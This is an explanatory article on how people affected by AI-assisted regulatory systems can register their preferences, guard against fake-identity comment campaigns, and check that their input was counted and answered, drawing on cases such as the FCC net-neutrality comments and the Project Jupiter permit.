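# How people affected by an automated regulatory system can register their preferences and check that these were considered

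## What a participant registers and what can later be checked

An automated regulatory system is software that recommends or sets rules for a regulator, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The people and organisations that a rule would affect are its stakeholders, and regulators commonly ask them what they want through a comment period, a hearing or a survey. When software helps turn their answers into a rule, stakeholders need a way to enter their preferences in a form the software can use and a way to find out afterwards what happened to their input.

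Nobody is known to run a complete system of this kind, but its parts exist separately. Government agencies take public comments and increasingly use AI to read them, cities let residents vote on part of the budget (participatory budgeting), researchers build models of what people prefer, and some voting systems let voters check the count. The evidence on how well a complete system might work comes from these parts.

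### Regulation and the degrees of automation

Legislation and regulation differ in who approves the rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls rules that a legislature must approve "primary laws" and rules that a minister, a cabinet or a head of government can approve "subordinate regulations". The OECD counts both as regulations, but here the word covers only the subordinate kind, including rules that agencies issue under a statute. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) uses the US Clean Air Act as its example. Congress set the aims of less pollution and better public health, and the Environmental Protection Agency writes the detailed limits. To write them, the agency has to decide how much economic cost a given cut in pollution is worth. That is a question of values, and the agency answers it with much less public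 debate than Congress had.

Consultation is also slightly weaker for subordinate regulations than for primary laws. On the OECD's scale from 0 to 4, the average quality of stakeholder engagement in 2024 was 2.16 for subordinate regulations and 2.26 for primary laws. Checking was already weak before any automation. Oversight and quality control scored lowest of all the aspects measured, at 0.37 out of 1 for subordinate regulations. Of 38 countries, 33 have a body that oversees consultation, but only 15 require policy makers to consider what that body tells them.

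In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule with an explanation, takes public comments (sometimes millions), and then issues a final rule with a detailed justification (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The agency must by law consider and answer the comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is poor.

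Software can do varying amounts of this work. At the least, a program groups or summarises the comments and staff do the rest. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

The best-documented plan to draft rules with AI comes from the US Department of Transportation. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department intended to write rules with Gemini, Google's AI language model. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before, and one of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini would do 80% to 90% of the writing. The presenter took a topic from the audience and had Gemini produce a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one staff member remembered that the actual regulatory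 text was missing. At a later meeting the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

By then, the only reported use of AI was in drafting one aviation rule, still unpublished, according to a staff member briefed on it. The rest of ProPublica's report describes intentions. The report relies on department records, meeting notes and interviews with six employees, most of whom disliked what they had heard. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the government doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort. The report does not explain how public comments would reach the model or what the model would do with them.

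The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since written an AI policy for its own staff, dated 26 August, though the effective date in the text still reads "JULY XX, 2026". It requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI result used in a final action document. It also requires prompts and outputs to be deleted automatically after seven days, although staff must first move anything that counts as an official record into a recordkeeping system. Comment periods usually last longer than a week, so someone who later wants to know what instructions the model received about her comment depends on an employee having judged the prompt to be an official record and saved it.

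A participant may not know that the agency prompted an AI system at all. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling argues that US agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings and that readers cannot reliably detect AI-written text (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). A person who wants to challenge improper AI use in court therefore cannot tell which rules to challenge.

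At the recommending degree, software proposes what the rule should be and a human accepts or rejects the proposal. SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Gemini, picked out US regulations to rescind. Elon Musk's so-called Department of Government Efficiency used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's rules. Goodwin and Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* (2026), write that the housing department's staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool, whose recommendations were otherwise presumed correct. Goodwin works for an advocacy group that opposes this use of AI. Because officials had to do this extra work only when they disagreed, the human's final say may have little effect. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, also warns of a drift towards rubber-stamping, and suggests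 that agencies should generate no more AI text than their staff have time to examine.

At the far end, the software's output becomes the rule without a human decision in between. The nearest working examples come from business. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) discusses a 2013 proposal by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, modelled on ride-hailing apps, to measure outcomes continuously, adjust the rules to the measurements, and let passengers' ratings remove bad drivers. The paper uses "algorithmic regulation" to mean steering individuals with scores and incentives, which differs from writing general rules for a regulator. The two overlap where measurements change a rule automatically. The paper also warns that people can supply the data that drives such a system without knowing that they are taking part in it. A passenger who gives a driver four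 stars registers an opinion of the ride, but hardly a considered view on how a city should regulate taxis.

### The proposal by Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras

Hofweber and colleagues start from the stakeholders rather than from the agency's workload, as most of these uses do. Their design belongs at the recommending degree. They reject giving one large language model the statute and all the comments and asking it for a rule, because the public can't inspect such a model. It will give reasons if asked, but nobody can tell whether those reasons determined its answer or whether it composed them afterwards.

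Hofweber and colleagues propose giving each stakeholder group its own AI agent, which models only that group's preferences. Members enter what they want through a website or phone app, perhaps as a yes or no, a ranking of options or something richer, and the agent learns from these entries. A stated procedure, called an aggregation rule, then combines the preferences from all the agents into one result. The system adds the known facts and the limits set by law, and sends a recommendation to a human regulator. The regulator may decline to follow it, but Hofweber and colleagues think a public justification would then be advisable and could be compulsory. If the facts or the public's values change later, the system can repeat the calculation and notify the regulator that an old rule no longer fits.

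Choosing a rule for aggregating preferences is a value judgement. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of polluting power plants that could all go into one neighbourhood or be spread over several. Under a simple majority vote, everyone who lives elsewhere can outvote that one neighbourhood. If votes count in proportion to how badly the decision would hurt each voter, the people next to the plants get more say, possibly enough to stop all the plants from going there. Hofweber and colleagues want the system to state openly which rule it uses and why.

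Under the proposal, it would be explicit whether and how stakeholders' preferences entered the recommendation, "not something to be taken on faith". Both the system and its aggregation rule would be public.

Publishing the rule delivers part of that promise, because anyone who has the groups' preferences and the rule can check how the recommendation follows from them. The earlier step, in which an agent learns a group's preferences from thousands of entries, is harder to check. The agent may be as opaque as the single model that Hofweber and colleagues reject, and a resident who reads the published rule still cannot tell whether her entry reached the agent or whether the agent describes her neighbours fairly. The paper does not provide receipts, identity checks, a defence against people who try to manipulate the input, or a way to complain. It also does not settle who defines the groups,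 and so decides whether a shopkeeper who lives above the shop counts as a business or a resident, or who chooses the value that the aggregation rule should serve.

Hofweber and colleagues present this as a vision and a roadmap, and say that no such system has been built for regulation. They write that the input mechanism still "needs to be worked out" and could draw on the existing participation platforms Consul and Decidim and on the Stadtidee project in the Swiss town of Aarau.

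### A worked example: night deliveries

To illustrate the missing pieces, suppose a city uses an automated regulatory system to set its rule on night-time deliveries by lorry. Option A puts all night deliveries on one street, option B spreads them over five streets, and option C bans them. As with the power plants, option A concentrates the nuisance on a few people.

Each participant scores every option from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), and may use decimals. A thousand people take part. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone within a group gives the same scores.

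| Group | People | A: one street | B: five streets | C: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the street in option A | 100 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Other residents | 800 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Delivery workers and shopkeepers | 100 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The 800 other residents hardly mind either way. Both groups of 100 care a great deal, and they want opposite things.

### Four checks, and influence

One resident of the street, for example, enters 0, 6 and 10. These numbers are her submission, a term that also covers a written comment, a ranking or an answer to a question. She could reasonably want to check four things about her submission.

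She can ask whether the city received her submission unchanged and has not edited it since. The stored record should read 0, 6, 10.

She can ask whether the system represented her preferences correctly. Plain scores leave little room for error. If she had instead written that the lorries keep her awake but the bakery needs its flour, a person or a program would have had to decide whether that supports B or C, and could have got it wrong. A group agent adds another possible error, because it may describe the street's residents well on the whole and still misdescribe her.

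Whether the system counted a participant's scores is a separate question. Every participant's scores should go into the calculation once, with the weight that the published rule gives them.

Finally, she can check whether the city answered with reasons. The city has to explain its choice and address what she raised, so a note of thanks is not enough. One explanation may serve for everyone who raised the same point.

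A submission can pass one check and fail another. For example, an agency may archive an exact copy of a comment under the wrong heading, or report a correct total without any explanation. Each check therefore needs its own evidence, and a confirmation email does not prove that the agency considered the comment.

None of the four checks measures influence, the difference that a submission made to the outcome. Influence can be zero even when all four pass. Among a thousand participants, the same option will often come first with or without one resident's scores, and this doesn't mean that anything went wrong. Influence can also be zero because officials had already made up their minds, even if they replied carefully to every objection. US agencies may not fully prejudge important questions, as Ascher notes, but an outsider can't easily tell from a courteous refusal whether they did. A submission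 can also have influence when a check fails, as when software misreads a comment and the result shifts in a direction its author never wanted.

Checking whether submissions influenced a recommendation requires a different kind of test, such as running the system again with some submissions removed or changed to see whether the recommendation changes (a counterfactual rerun). The test can also remove or change a group's submissions all at once, since the street's hundred residents might be able to change the result together even if no single resident could.

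### From registration to dispute

In the delivery case a submission would pass through these steps:

1. The city announces the question, the options and who may take part, and confirms that each participant is a real and eligible person.
2. The participant enters her preferences in the form that the city has chosen, here a score for each option.
3. The system stores the submission and gives her a receipt, a code that lets her find it later in a published record.
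4. Software puts the submission into a form that the aggregation rule can use. Scores need almost no work. Written comments need sorting, and a group agent needs a preference model, which predicts what the group would prefer among given options.
5. The aggregation rule combines the preferences and produces a recommendation.
6. The regulator follows the recommendation or departs from it, and publishes the decision with reasons.
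7. The participant, or someone acting for her, compares the receipt, the record, the count and the reasons.
8. If something does not match, she takes the discrepancy to a body that can order a correction and, where necessary, a new calculation.

The four checks cover steps 3 to 6, so they do not protect against a failure at step 1. If a delivery company enters 500 invented residents, the system can still pass all four checks by receiving their scores unchanged, representing the scores correctly, counting each resident once and answering them with reasons.

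## Deciding who may take part and confirming that they are real

The city in the delivery example has to decide who counts as a genuine participant before it can look for invented residents. The natural answer is anyone the rule affects, but someone has to decide which effects count. For example, a lorry driver who would lose his night shift under a ban may live in another town. Organisations are also harder to count, since a delivery firm with 40 drivers could take part once as a firm, 40 times through its drivers, or both.

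These choices can decide the outcome. Suppose the city simply adds up the scores that each option receives. The totals then depend on whom it admits:

| Who takes part | A: one street | B: five streets | C: ban | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 5,800 | 6,040 | 5,400 | B |
| Everyone except delivery workers and shopkeepers | 4,800 | 5,240 | 5,400 | C |
| Everyone except residents of the street in option A | 5,800 | 5,440 | 4,400 | A |

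Each person's scores are the same in every row. If the city leaves out the delivery workers and shopkeepers, reasoning that sleep is a matter for residents, the ban wins. If it leaves out the street's residents, perhaps because it took its list from a property register and most of them rent, all the lorries go down their street. The city therefore needs to publish its definition of who may take part, and hear objections from people it has excluded, before anyone enters a score. Otherwise, officials could look at the scores and pick the definition that produces the rule they want.

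### Open participation, a register or a random sample

Under open participation, anyone who finds the question may answer it. US agencies take comments this way. Open participation includes people no official thought of, such as a nurse who cycles down the street at 4 a.m., but it leaves out people who never hear of the consultation, cannot read its language or have no time. It also favours groups that can organise their supporters, and the number of answers is a poor guide to how many affected people hold a view.

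With a register, the city lists the affected people in advance, gives each of them one access code and accepts one submission per code. The list usually exists for some other purpose, so it may omit people the rule affects. Electoral rolls commonly omit foreign residents, property registers omit tenants, and both omit drivers from other towns. Fraser Henderson argues in The Consultation Institute's *Do you feel the registrain?* that verified participation is "mostly flawed" without an equivalent of the electoral register for stakeholders. His objection is strongest for a rule that affects people in many places, such as a national pension rule. For noise on six known streets, a list of addresses would cover the residents fairly well, but not the drivers.

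The third way is to invite people at random. An organiser typically writes to addresses drawn from a list, asks who is willing to take part, and then makes a second draw from the volunteers to match the population on traits such as age and district. Campaigners cannot put themselves forward, and invented residents won't be invited because they have no address on the list.

But the draw leaves out almost everybody, including people with a lot at stake. If the city drew 50 of the thousand people in the example at random, it would get five residents of the affected street on average, but two or fewer in about one draw in ten. The city can prevent this by drawing separately from each group, but it must then define the groups. The second draw also cannot fully correct for refusals, because people who accept may differ from people of the same age and district who decline.

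A city could ask a random sample for scores and let everyone submit arguments. The two kinds of input need different protection. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the US Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that the emphasis is on the substance of distinct arguments. A sound argument about braking distances is equally sound whoever sent it, but a first-hand report of lost sleep is worth less if the person reporting it does not exist. In a system that adds up scores, every extra user account that submits one changes the total.

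### Fake-identity attacks

In a fake-identity attack, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one actor takes part under many invented or stolen names. In the delivery example, B leads A by 240 points. Each fake account that gives A 10 points and B 0 narrows the gap by 10, so 25 accounts would put A ahead by 6,050 to 6,040. A haulage company that prefers a single route could therefore reverse the result by adding 2.5% to the number of participants.

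In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). About 8.5 million came from a campaign that the largest broadband companies ran in secret, and a 19-year-old student in California apparently sent 7.7 million more with automated software, as The Daily Beast reported.

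The student made up identities, while the broadband campaign used the names of real people. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, but the firms copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed. One firm used records stolen in a data breach and posted online, according to Fortune (2021). Three of the companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines. The difference matters for any remedy because only real people can complain that their names were stolen.

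The evidence is much thinner for the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the plan arrived through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to a small number of the supposed senders. Five replied; two confirmed their message and three said they knew nothing about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

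CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, although the company does offer that service. He says the campaign contacted more than half a million people from a database of advocates, and suggests that the three who denied writing may have forgotten. Citing confidentiality agreements, he would not explain how the comments were produced. The district says it had too few replies to draw a conclusion. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, three denials would be compatible with a true share of denials anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People angry to find their name on a letter may also be more likely to reply than people who sent one. Mary Nichols, a former head of California's state air regulator, correctly wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a majority of respondents had not submitted the comments, but that majority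 was three of five people.

It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the decision. Canary Media reported that the board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an effect, and agenda items there usually draw only a handful of comments. But the consultant who ran the campaign said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the plan.

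In the spring of 2026 the US Department of Labor took comments on a proposal to make it easier for workplace retirement plans to offer private equity and cryptocurrency. Close to 12,000 of roughly 47,000 comments showed signs of coordination, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. These comments all supported the proposal, followed five templates down to the line breaks, and arrived between 29 April and 5 May. Bloomberg traced some of the names and found two people who had died before the comments arrived and others who denied writing anything, according to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*. The nearly 30,000 opposing comments came in over nine weeks in varied wording, mostly with email addresses and signatures.

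Three Democratic lawmakers asked for a federal investigation in September 2026. Nobody has established who sent the 12,000 comments, or how many used a person's name without permission. The department replied that it considers the substance of a comment, not who sent it or how many others made the same point. This is a reasonable defence for an agency that weighs arguments, because 12,000 copies of five letters add no arguments beyond those in the five letters, but it would fail in a system that treated each comment as one person's preference.

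The public comment count on regulations.gov, the website where more than 200 US agencies collect comments, could be inflated without false names. Anyone who attached a file could say that it represented several people and enter a number from 1 to 999,999, which the site added to the count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe trying this on a federal land agency's docket, the public file for a rule. The count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

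Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants. The site showed 496,606 received, but the agency had posted only 164,654. Such a gap can have an innocent cause. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one representative letter for a mass campaign, which probably explains most of the gap between the 121,798 comments received on its recent water rule and the 2,095 posted. A maintenance order for one aircraft model had 656,575 comments received and four posted, which is harder to explain.

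The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and relabelled the figure as a count of submissions six days later. It did not correct the old totals. The new label is more accurate, but the count still does not show how many people took part, because a letter with 5,000 genuine signatures now adds one, as does a letter from an invented person.

### Why detecting AI-written text does not settle the matter

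An agency cannot identify fake participants by looking for text that a language model wrote. Someone who writes poorly in the official language may ask a language model to turn her notes into a clear letter, and the letter still expresses her view. Fake comments also do not require a language model. Millions of the net-neutrality comments submitted in 2017 were fake, and language models could not yet write convincing letters for the public. If CiviClick's account is true, people wrote the text in that case, but the names may still be wrong.

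So even a perfect detector of AI text would reject some real people and admit some invented ones. Existing detectors are worse, as Dooling's point about spotting AI text in agencies' own rules suggests. A system that collects scores has no text to examine, and a 10 or a 0 looks the same whoever typed it.

Matching wording is better evidence, but only of coordination. Thousands of real people may sign the same form letter because they agree with it. The five templates exposed the Labor Department comments, but a language model could have written 12,000 different letters, leaving no matching wording to find.

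Technical traces have the same weakness, as a dispute in New Mexico showed. Attorney General Raúl Torrez analysed all 17,419 comments that the state's environment department received on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. About 60% were the same supportive form letter and came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each. Another 4,700, mostly opposed to the permit, came from only 17 addresses, according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*.

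A limit of one comment per internet address would have let through most of the form letters and deleted nearly all of the 4,700. That would be unfair if, for example, an environmental group had collected its members' comments and forwarded them from its own server. Torrez said his analysis did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment or what they intended. He asked the department to preserve the technical records, set the suspect comments aside and mark them as unverified, and have the hearing officer rule on whether they count as evidence of public interest. If a comment is marked instead of deleted, its author can still come forward.

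### Email confirmation

The simplest check uses an email address. The system stores the submission as unconfirmed and sends a one-time link to the address given. It counts the submission only when someone opens the link and confirms. A second link lets the recipient report that the submission isn't theirs.

The New Mexico Environment Department at first sent commenters only an automatic acknowledgement, but this still exposed some of the false comments. *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (Bowling, 2026) reports that Darien Fernandez, a town councillor in Taos, found an email thanking him for a comment he had never made. The sender had entered his real email address but a telephone number that was not his. In August the department changed its portal so that people can confirm or disown comments submitted in their names, according to *New Mexico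 environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (KSFR, 2026).

By then people had reported about 42 of more than 17,500 comments as possibly fraudulent, far fewer than the more than 10,000 form letters that Torrez later flagged. Perhaps most of the form letters came from supporters who had willingly pressed a button on the project's website, or perhaps most of the people named never noticed that their names had been used. The number of complaints is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a confirmation link could have settled this at the time.

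Email confirmation stops people from using addresses they cannot access. It does little against the 25 accounts in the delivery example, because the haulage company can create 25 mailboxes in an afternoon and click every link. It also creates a moderate privacy risk, because the city holds a list connecting email addresses to opinions, and that list could leak. People without email need a way to take part on paper, with its own check. The system will also drop real participants whose confirmation message went to a spam folder, so it should send a reminder and publish how many submissions remained unconfirmed.

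### Contacting a sample

The city can check a random sample of submissions by asking the named people whether they wrote or approved them. It should find their contact details independently, since a telephone number on a false submission may belong to the person who sent it. If the city asks within days, people who deny a submission are less likely to have simply forgotten it.

The city has to contact enough people to have a good chance of finding false submissions. If 25 of 1,025 submissions are false and the city contacts 50 people, it has a 28% chance of reaching none of the 25. It needs to contact about 115 for a 95% chance of reaching at least one. This assumes that everyone replies, and in South Coast almost nobody did. In an earlier check on a US retirement rule, 40% of the people who answered the Wall Street Journal in 2017 said they had not written the comments in their names, Financial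 Advisor reported.

Checking a sample shows roughly how many accounts are false but leaves most of them in place. Those 115 contacts would uncover about three of the 25 false accounts. Deleting three would be enough to put B back in front, but if the company had entered 50, the check would remove only five or six and the company would still win. The city should therefore decide in advance what share of denials will make it extend the check to everyone or reopen the consultation.

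This method requires nothing extra of most participants, so it excludes few people. But an official has to telephone some people at home about a political opinion, which could frighten a tenant who has criticised the city as her landlord. Shared names can also cause mistakes. Oracle said that the disputed comments it had finished reviewing came from residents who shared a name with someone else, according to KVIA's *New Mexico DOJ investigates alleged fake public comments on Project Jupiter* (2026). Oracle had an interest in that finding and was still looking into other submissions, but a person who denies writing a comment may indeed be a namesake of the person who sent it.

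### Government identity

With a government identity check, the participant signs in through an official service that has already examined her documents. The service confirms her identity to the consultation system, which checks that she is on the list of eligible people and accepts one submission from her. This almost completely prevents the use of invented identities, so the 25 accounts would require 25 real residents. It also makes stolen names much harder to use, because the thief needs the victim's login as well.

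It is also the most intrusive of these checks if the city stores the name next to the opinion. The city can reduce the risk by having a separate body perform the check and issue an anonymous code, but participants must then trust the two bodies not to compare records. The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity requires member states to offer an electronic wallet that lets people prove a single fact, such as their age or place of residence, without revealing the rest of a document.

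People without papers, recent migrants and foreign drivers may have no accepted form of identification. Others will give up. Henderson admits to entering junk details when a website forces him to register, and expects that fewer people will finish a consultation the more effort it demands. He notes that judges in Northern Ireland criticised a boundary commission for barriers to response that it had "unnecessarily erected", though he doubts that forced registration would make a consultation unlawful. Registration also benefits participants, because the organiser knows where to send the outcome.

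Henderson's compromise is to make registration optional, like guest checkout in an online shop. The city could then publish the result twice, with and without unverified submissions. If all thousand real participants had verified themselves, A would be ahead with the unverified submissions included and B would be ahead without them, so anyone could see that 25 unverified accounts had changed the result. In practice many real people would stay unverified, and the city would have to decide which result to use before it knew either.

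Organisations need a different check, because an official login shows that a person exists but not that they are authorised to speak for a company or council. Torrez found that 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations all came from one computer. Henderson recommends secure logins, invitations or digital signatures for such bodies, and they can meet these requirements more easily than private individuals can.

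### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials*. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products make it harder to confirm that someone is real. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

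An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. Her phone stores the credential. When she opens the delivery consultation, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that she holds a valid credential, along with a pseudonym used only for this consultation. The pseudonym stays the same if she returns, so the system can refuse a second submission. The city cannot learn her name from the proof, and the issuer does not learn where she used the credential. Even together, they cannot connect her name to her submission.

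This gives much of the protection of a government login with far less exposure, but it has gaps. A bare credential proves only that its holder is a person, so the city would also need proof that she lives on the street. If the city accepts three issuers, one person may be able to get three credentials and submit three times. If it accepts only one, that issuer can shut people out of public life by refusing or revoking a credential. Holders can also sell or lend their credentials. The haulage company would have to find 25 willing people instead of inventing them, which costs more and leaves witnesses, but a company with 25 employees might manage it.

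The best-known deployment, World (formerly Worldcoin), photographs a person's irises and compares a code derived from them with those of earlier applicants, to prevent anyone from enrolling twice. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data there for up to three months, after complaints that included the scanning of minors. An iris scan requires no official papers, but it excludes anyone who lives far from a camera or does not want to give a company such data, and people cannot replace their irises if the code leaks. For a rule about night deliveries, a code posted to each address may be a more proportionate check, with a separate route for drivers who live elsewhere.

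## Choosing how to ask people for their preferences

Once the city knows who may take part, it has to decide what to ask them. Hofweber and colleagues want the most accurate and informative answers for the least effort, but these aims conflict. A participant can tick yes or no in a second, but the city then learns nothing about her reasons. A three-page letter may contain everything the city needs to know but take her an evening to write.

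The format also limits what the city can do with the answers afterwards. For example, the city can turn scores into a ranking, but it cannot recover the scores from a ranking.

### Free comments

In a free comment, participants can write whatever they like. They are not limited to the city's options, and they can report things that officials do not know, such as lorries idling in a queue outside a nursing home. However, staff or a language model must sort the comments before an aggregation rule can use them, and the comments often lack information the rule needs. For example, a letter about idling lorries may not show whether its author prefers option B or option C, or by how much.

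Comments also differ in how much the people who write them know. *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2012) distinguishes four kinds of preference. People express spontaneous preferences with little thought. Group-framed preferences rest on what an organisation has told its supporters. People form informed preferences after considering reasonably full facts and arguments from both sides, and these become adaptive preferences when people adjust them to what seems workable. In a 2011 American survey, 81% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the health insurance exchanges in a recent law, but 57% to 58% had little or no confidence that the federal or state governments could run them.

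An election counts all four kinds of preference equally. Farina and colleagues argue that US rulemaking should not, because its legitimacy comes from reasoned deliberation, and people with spontaneous or group-framed preferences can give few reasons for them. They were responding to the law professor Nina Mendelson, who had found that agencies usually acknowledged mass comments and then ignored them. She asked why officials should disregard what citizens value when a rule depends on a choice between values.

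The disagreement is about how much someone must know before her preference deserves weight. A resident knows what a lorry at 3 a.m. does to her sleep without reading a cost-benefit analysis, so Mendelson's argument is strong there. It is weaker on how a ban would affect bread prices, which few people could estimate unaided. Farina and colleagues also concede that informed commenting favours companies and trade associations over individuals, because the documents are long and technical. Whatever format the city chooses, it should therefore give participants a short, balanced account of the likely effects before they answer.

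### Rating scales and rankings

On a rating scale, the participant gives each option a number, as in the delivery example. Rating three options takes a minute or two once she understands them. The numbers can be used directly in a calculation and show how strongly she feels, but people use scales differently. Two residents may both enter 10 even though one would lose far more sleep than the other.

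People can also exaggerate. The 800 other residents gave A 6 points and B 5.8. If 25 of them entered 10 for A and 0 for B instead, A would win by 5,900 points to 5,895. So 25 residents with a slight preference can reverse the result, just as 25 fake accounts could. An identity check wouldn't stop these residents, because they are real people.

In a ranking, participants put the options in order. They have no numbers to inflate, although they can still misstate the order. However, a ranking doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. The 800 other residents and the 100 delivery workers and shopkeepers would all submit the ranking A, B, C. The city would see that 900 people put A first and 100 put it last, but it couldn't tell that most of the 900 have only a weak preference.

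The effort of ranking options grows quickly with their number. San Francisco's school district let families rank as many of its 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm then matched children to schools. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents there. Many had toured several schools and struggled with information scattered online. Families with less time had to rank schools they knew less about, and parents relied heavily on what other parents they knew said. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly favoured a small set of schools.

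### When the best option is missing

Robertson and Salehi's main objection is that families cannot express some of their preferences by ranking schools. A family that wanted a good school near home could only rank the schools that existed. A council of African American parents asked the district to create strong programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, but nobody could enter that request on a ranked list. The lists also reflected what families could manage. Without school buses, a family with no car might leave out a distant school it would have liked. In 2018 the district's board voted to redesign the system, which had not reduced segregation as intended.

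The same thing could happen with night deliveries. A resident who wants quiet electric lorries has to rank three other options: deliveries on one street, deliveries spread over five streets, and a ban. If she ranks five streets first as the least bad, the city counts her as a supporter of spreading diesel lorries.

Robertson and Salehi suggest three remedies. People could weigh the qualities they care about, such as distance from home or language teaching, instead of ranking whole schools. They could have a say in the system's settings, such as which children get priority. They could also discuss together what the system should achieve and which qualities it should consider.

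Asking people to weigh qualities helps only if the list includes the qualities that matter to them. If the city asks about noise and delivery times but not about engines, the resident still cannot express her wish. Discussion could reveal the missing quality, but some people do not have free evenings for it, so Robertson and Salehi want it to take little of participants' time and to include help with travel and childcare. Their evidence comes from one school district with large inequalities, and they accept that preference lists can work well where participants have roughly equal power and resources.

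An easier precaution is to give every closed question a box where people can suggest a missing option. For these suggestions to have any effect, the city would have to announce in advance how many similar ones would make it add the option and ask everyone again.

### Pairwise comparisons and fitted preferences

In a pairwise comparison, the participant sees two options and picks one, then does the same with another pair. Each choice is simple, but the city needs many of them. A program uses the choices to estimate a utility function, a formula that gives every option a number. The higher an option's number is compared with the alternative's, the more likely the participant is to choose it.

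Suppose a resident's choices depend on two things: how many lorries pass her home each night, and how many hours late the shops receive their goods. The formula is

utility = −a × lorries − b × hours of delay

where a and b are the weights to find. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that if p is her probability of choosing the first option,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = utility of the first option − utility of the second.

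In one group of questions, the first option has 10 fewer lorries than the second but delays goods by one hour more. She picks it 9 times out of 12, so the odds are 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. In another group, the first option again has 10 fewer lorries but delays goods by three hours more. She picks it only 3 times out of 12, which gives −1.1. This produces two equations:

10a − b = 1.1

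10a − 3b = −1.1

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 1.1, and then a = 0.22, so an hour of delay matters as much to her as five lorries. We can now use the formula to estimate how often she would choose an option she never saw. If a plan removed 20 lorries but delayed goods by five hours, its utility would change by 0.22 × 20 − 1.1 × 5 = −1.1, so she would choose it over the present arrangement about 25% of the time.

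Real surveys vary nearly every question, and no weights fit all the answers perfectly, so the program searches for the weights that fit best. Those weights depend on the form of the formula as well as on the person. This formula treats the tenth lorry as exactly as bad as the first, although someone who has already woken up may hardly care about the tenth.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used this method with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations serving people in need. Staff chose the recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. The algorithm had to balance short drives for volunteers against greater need further away.

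Over a year, twenty-three people took part, including staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations. In a one-hour session, each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and five other factors. The factors came from earlier interviews with stakeholders. A program then fitted a linear formula to each person's choices, much like the one above. In another session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Some then compared 50 to 100 more pairs to update the fitted formula.

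Lee and colleagues tested both versions on 50 new pairs. Averaged over the 14 people with results, the fitted formulas predicted 83% of choices and the handwritten rules 78%. Accuracy varied widely between people. One volunteer's fitted formula was right 56% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin, while her own rule reached 80%. Ten of the 15 people who finished preferred the fitted formula and five preferred their own rule. But many had made the fitted formula last, so they may have preferred it because it matched their latest thinking.

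One employee of a recipient organisation kept his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and a fitted formula predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and when she wrote her rule, she decided that size should not matter. The method changed her preference as well as recording it, so the city should let participants see and correct the formula that will represent them.

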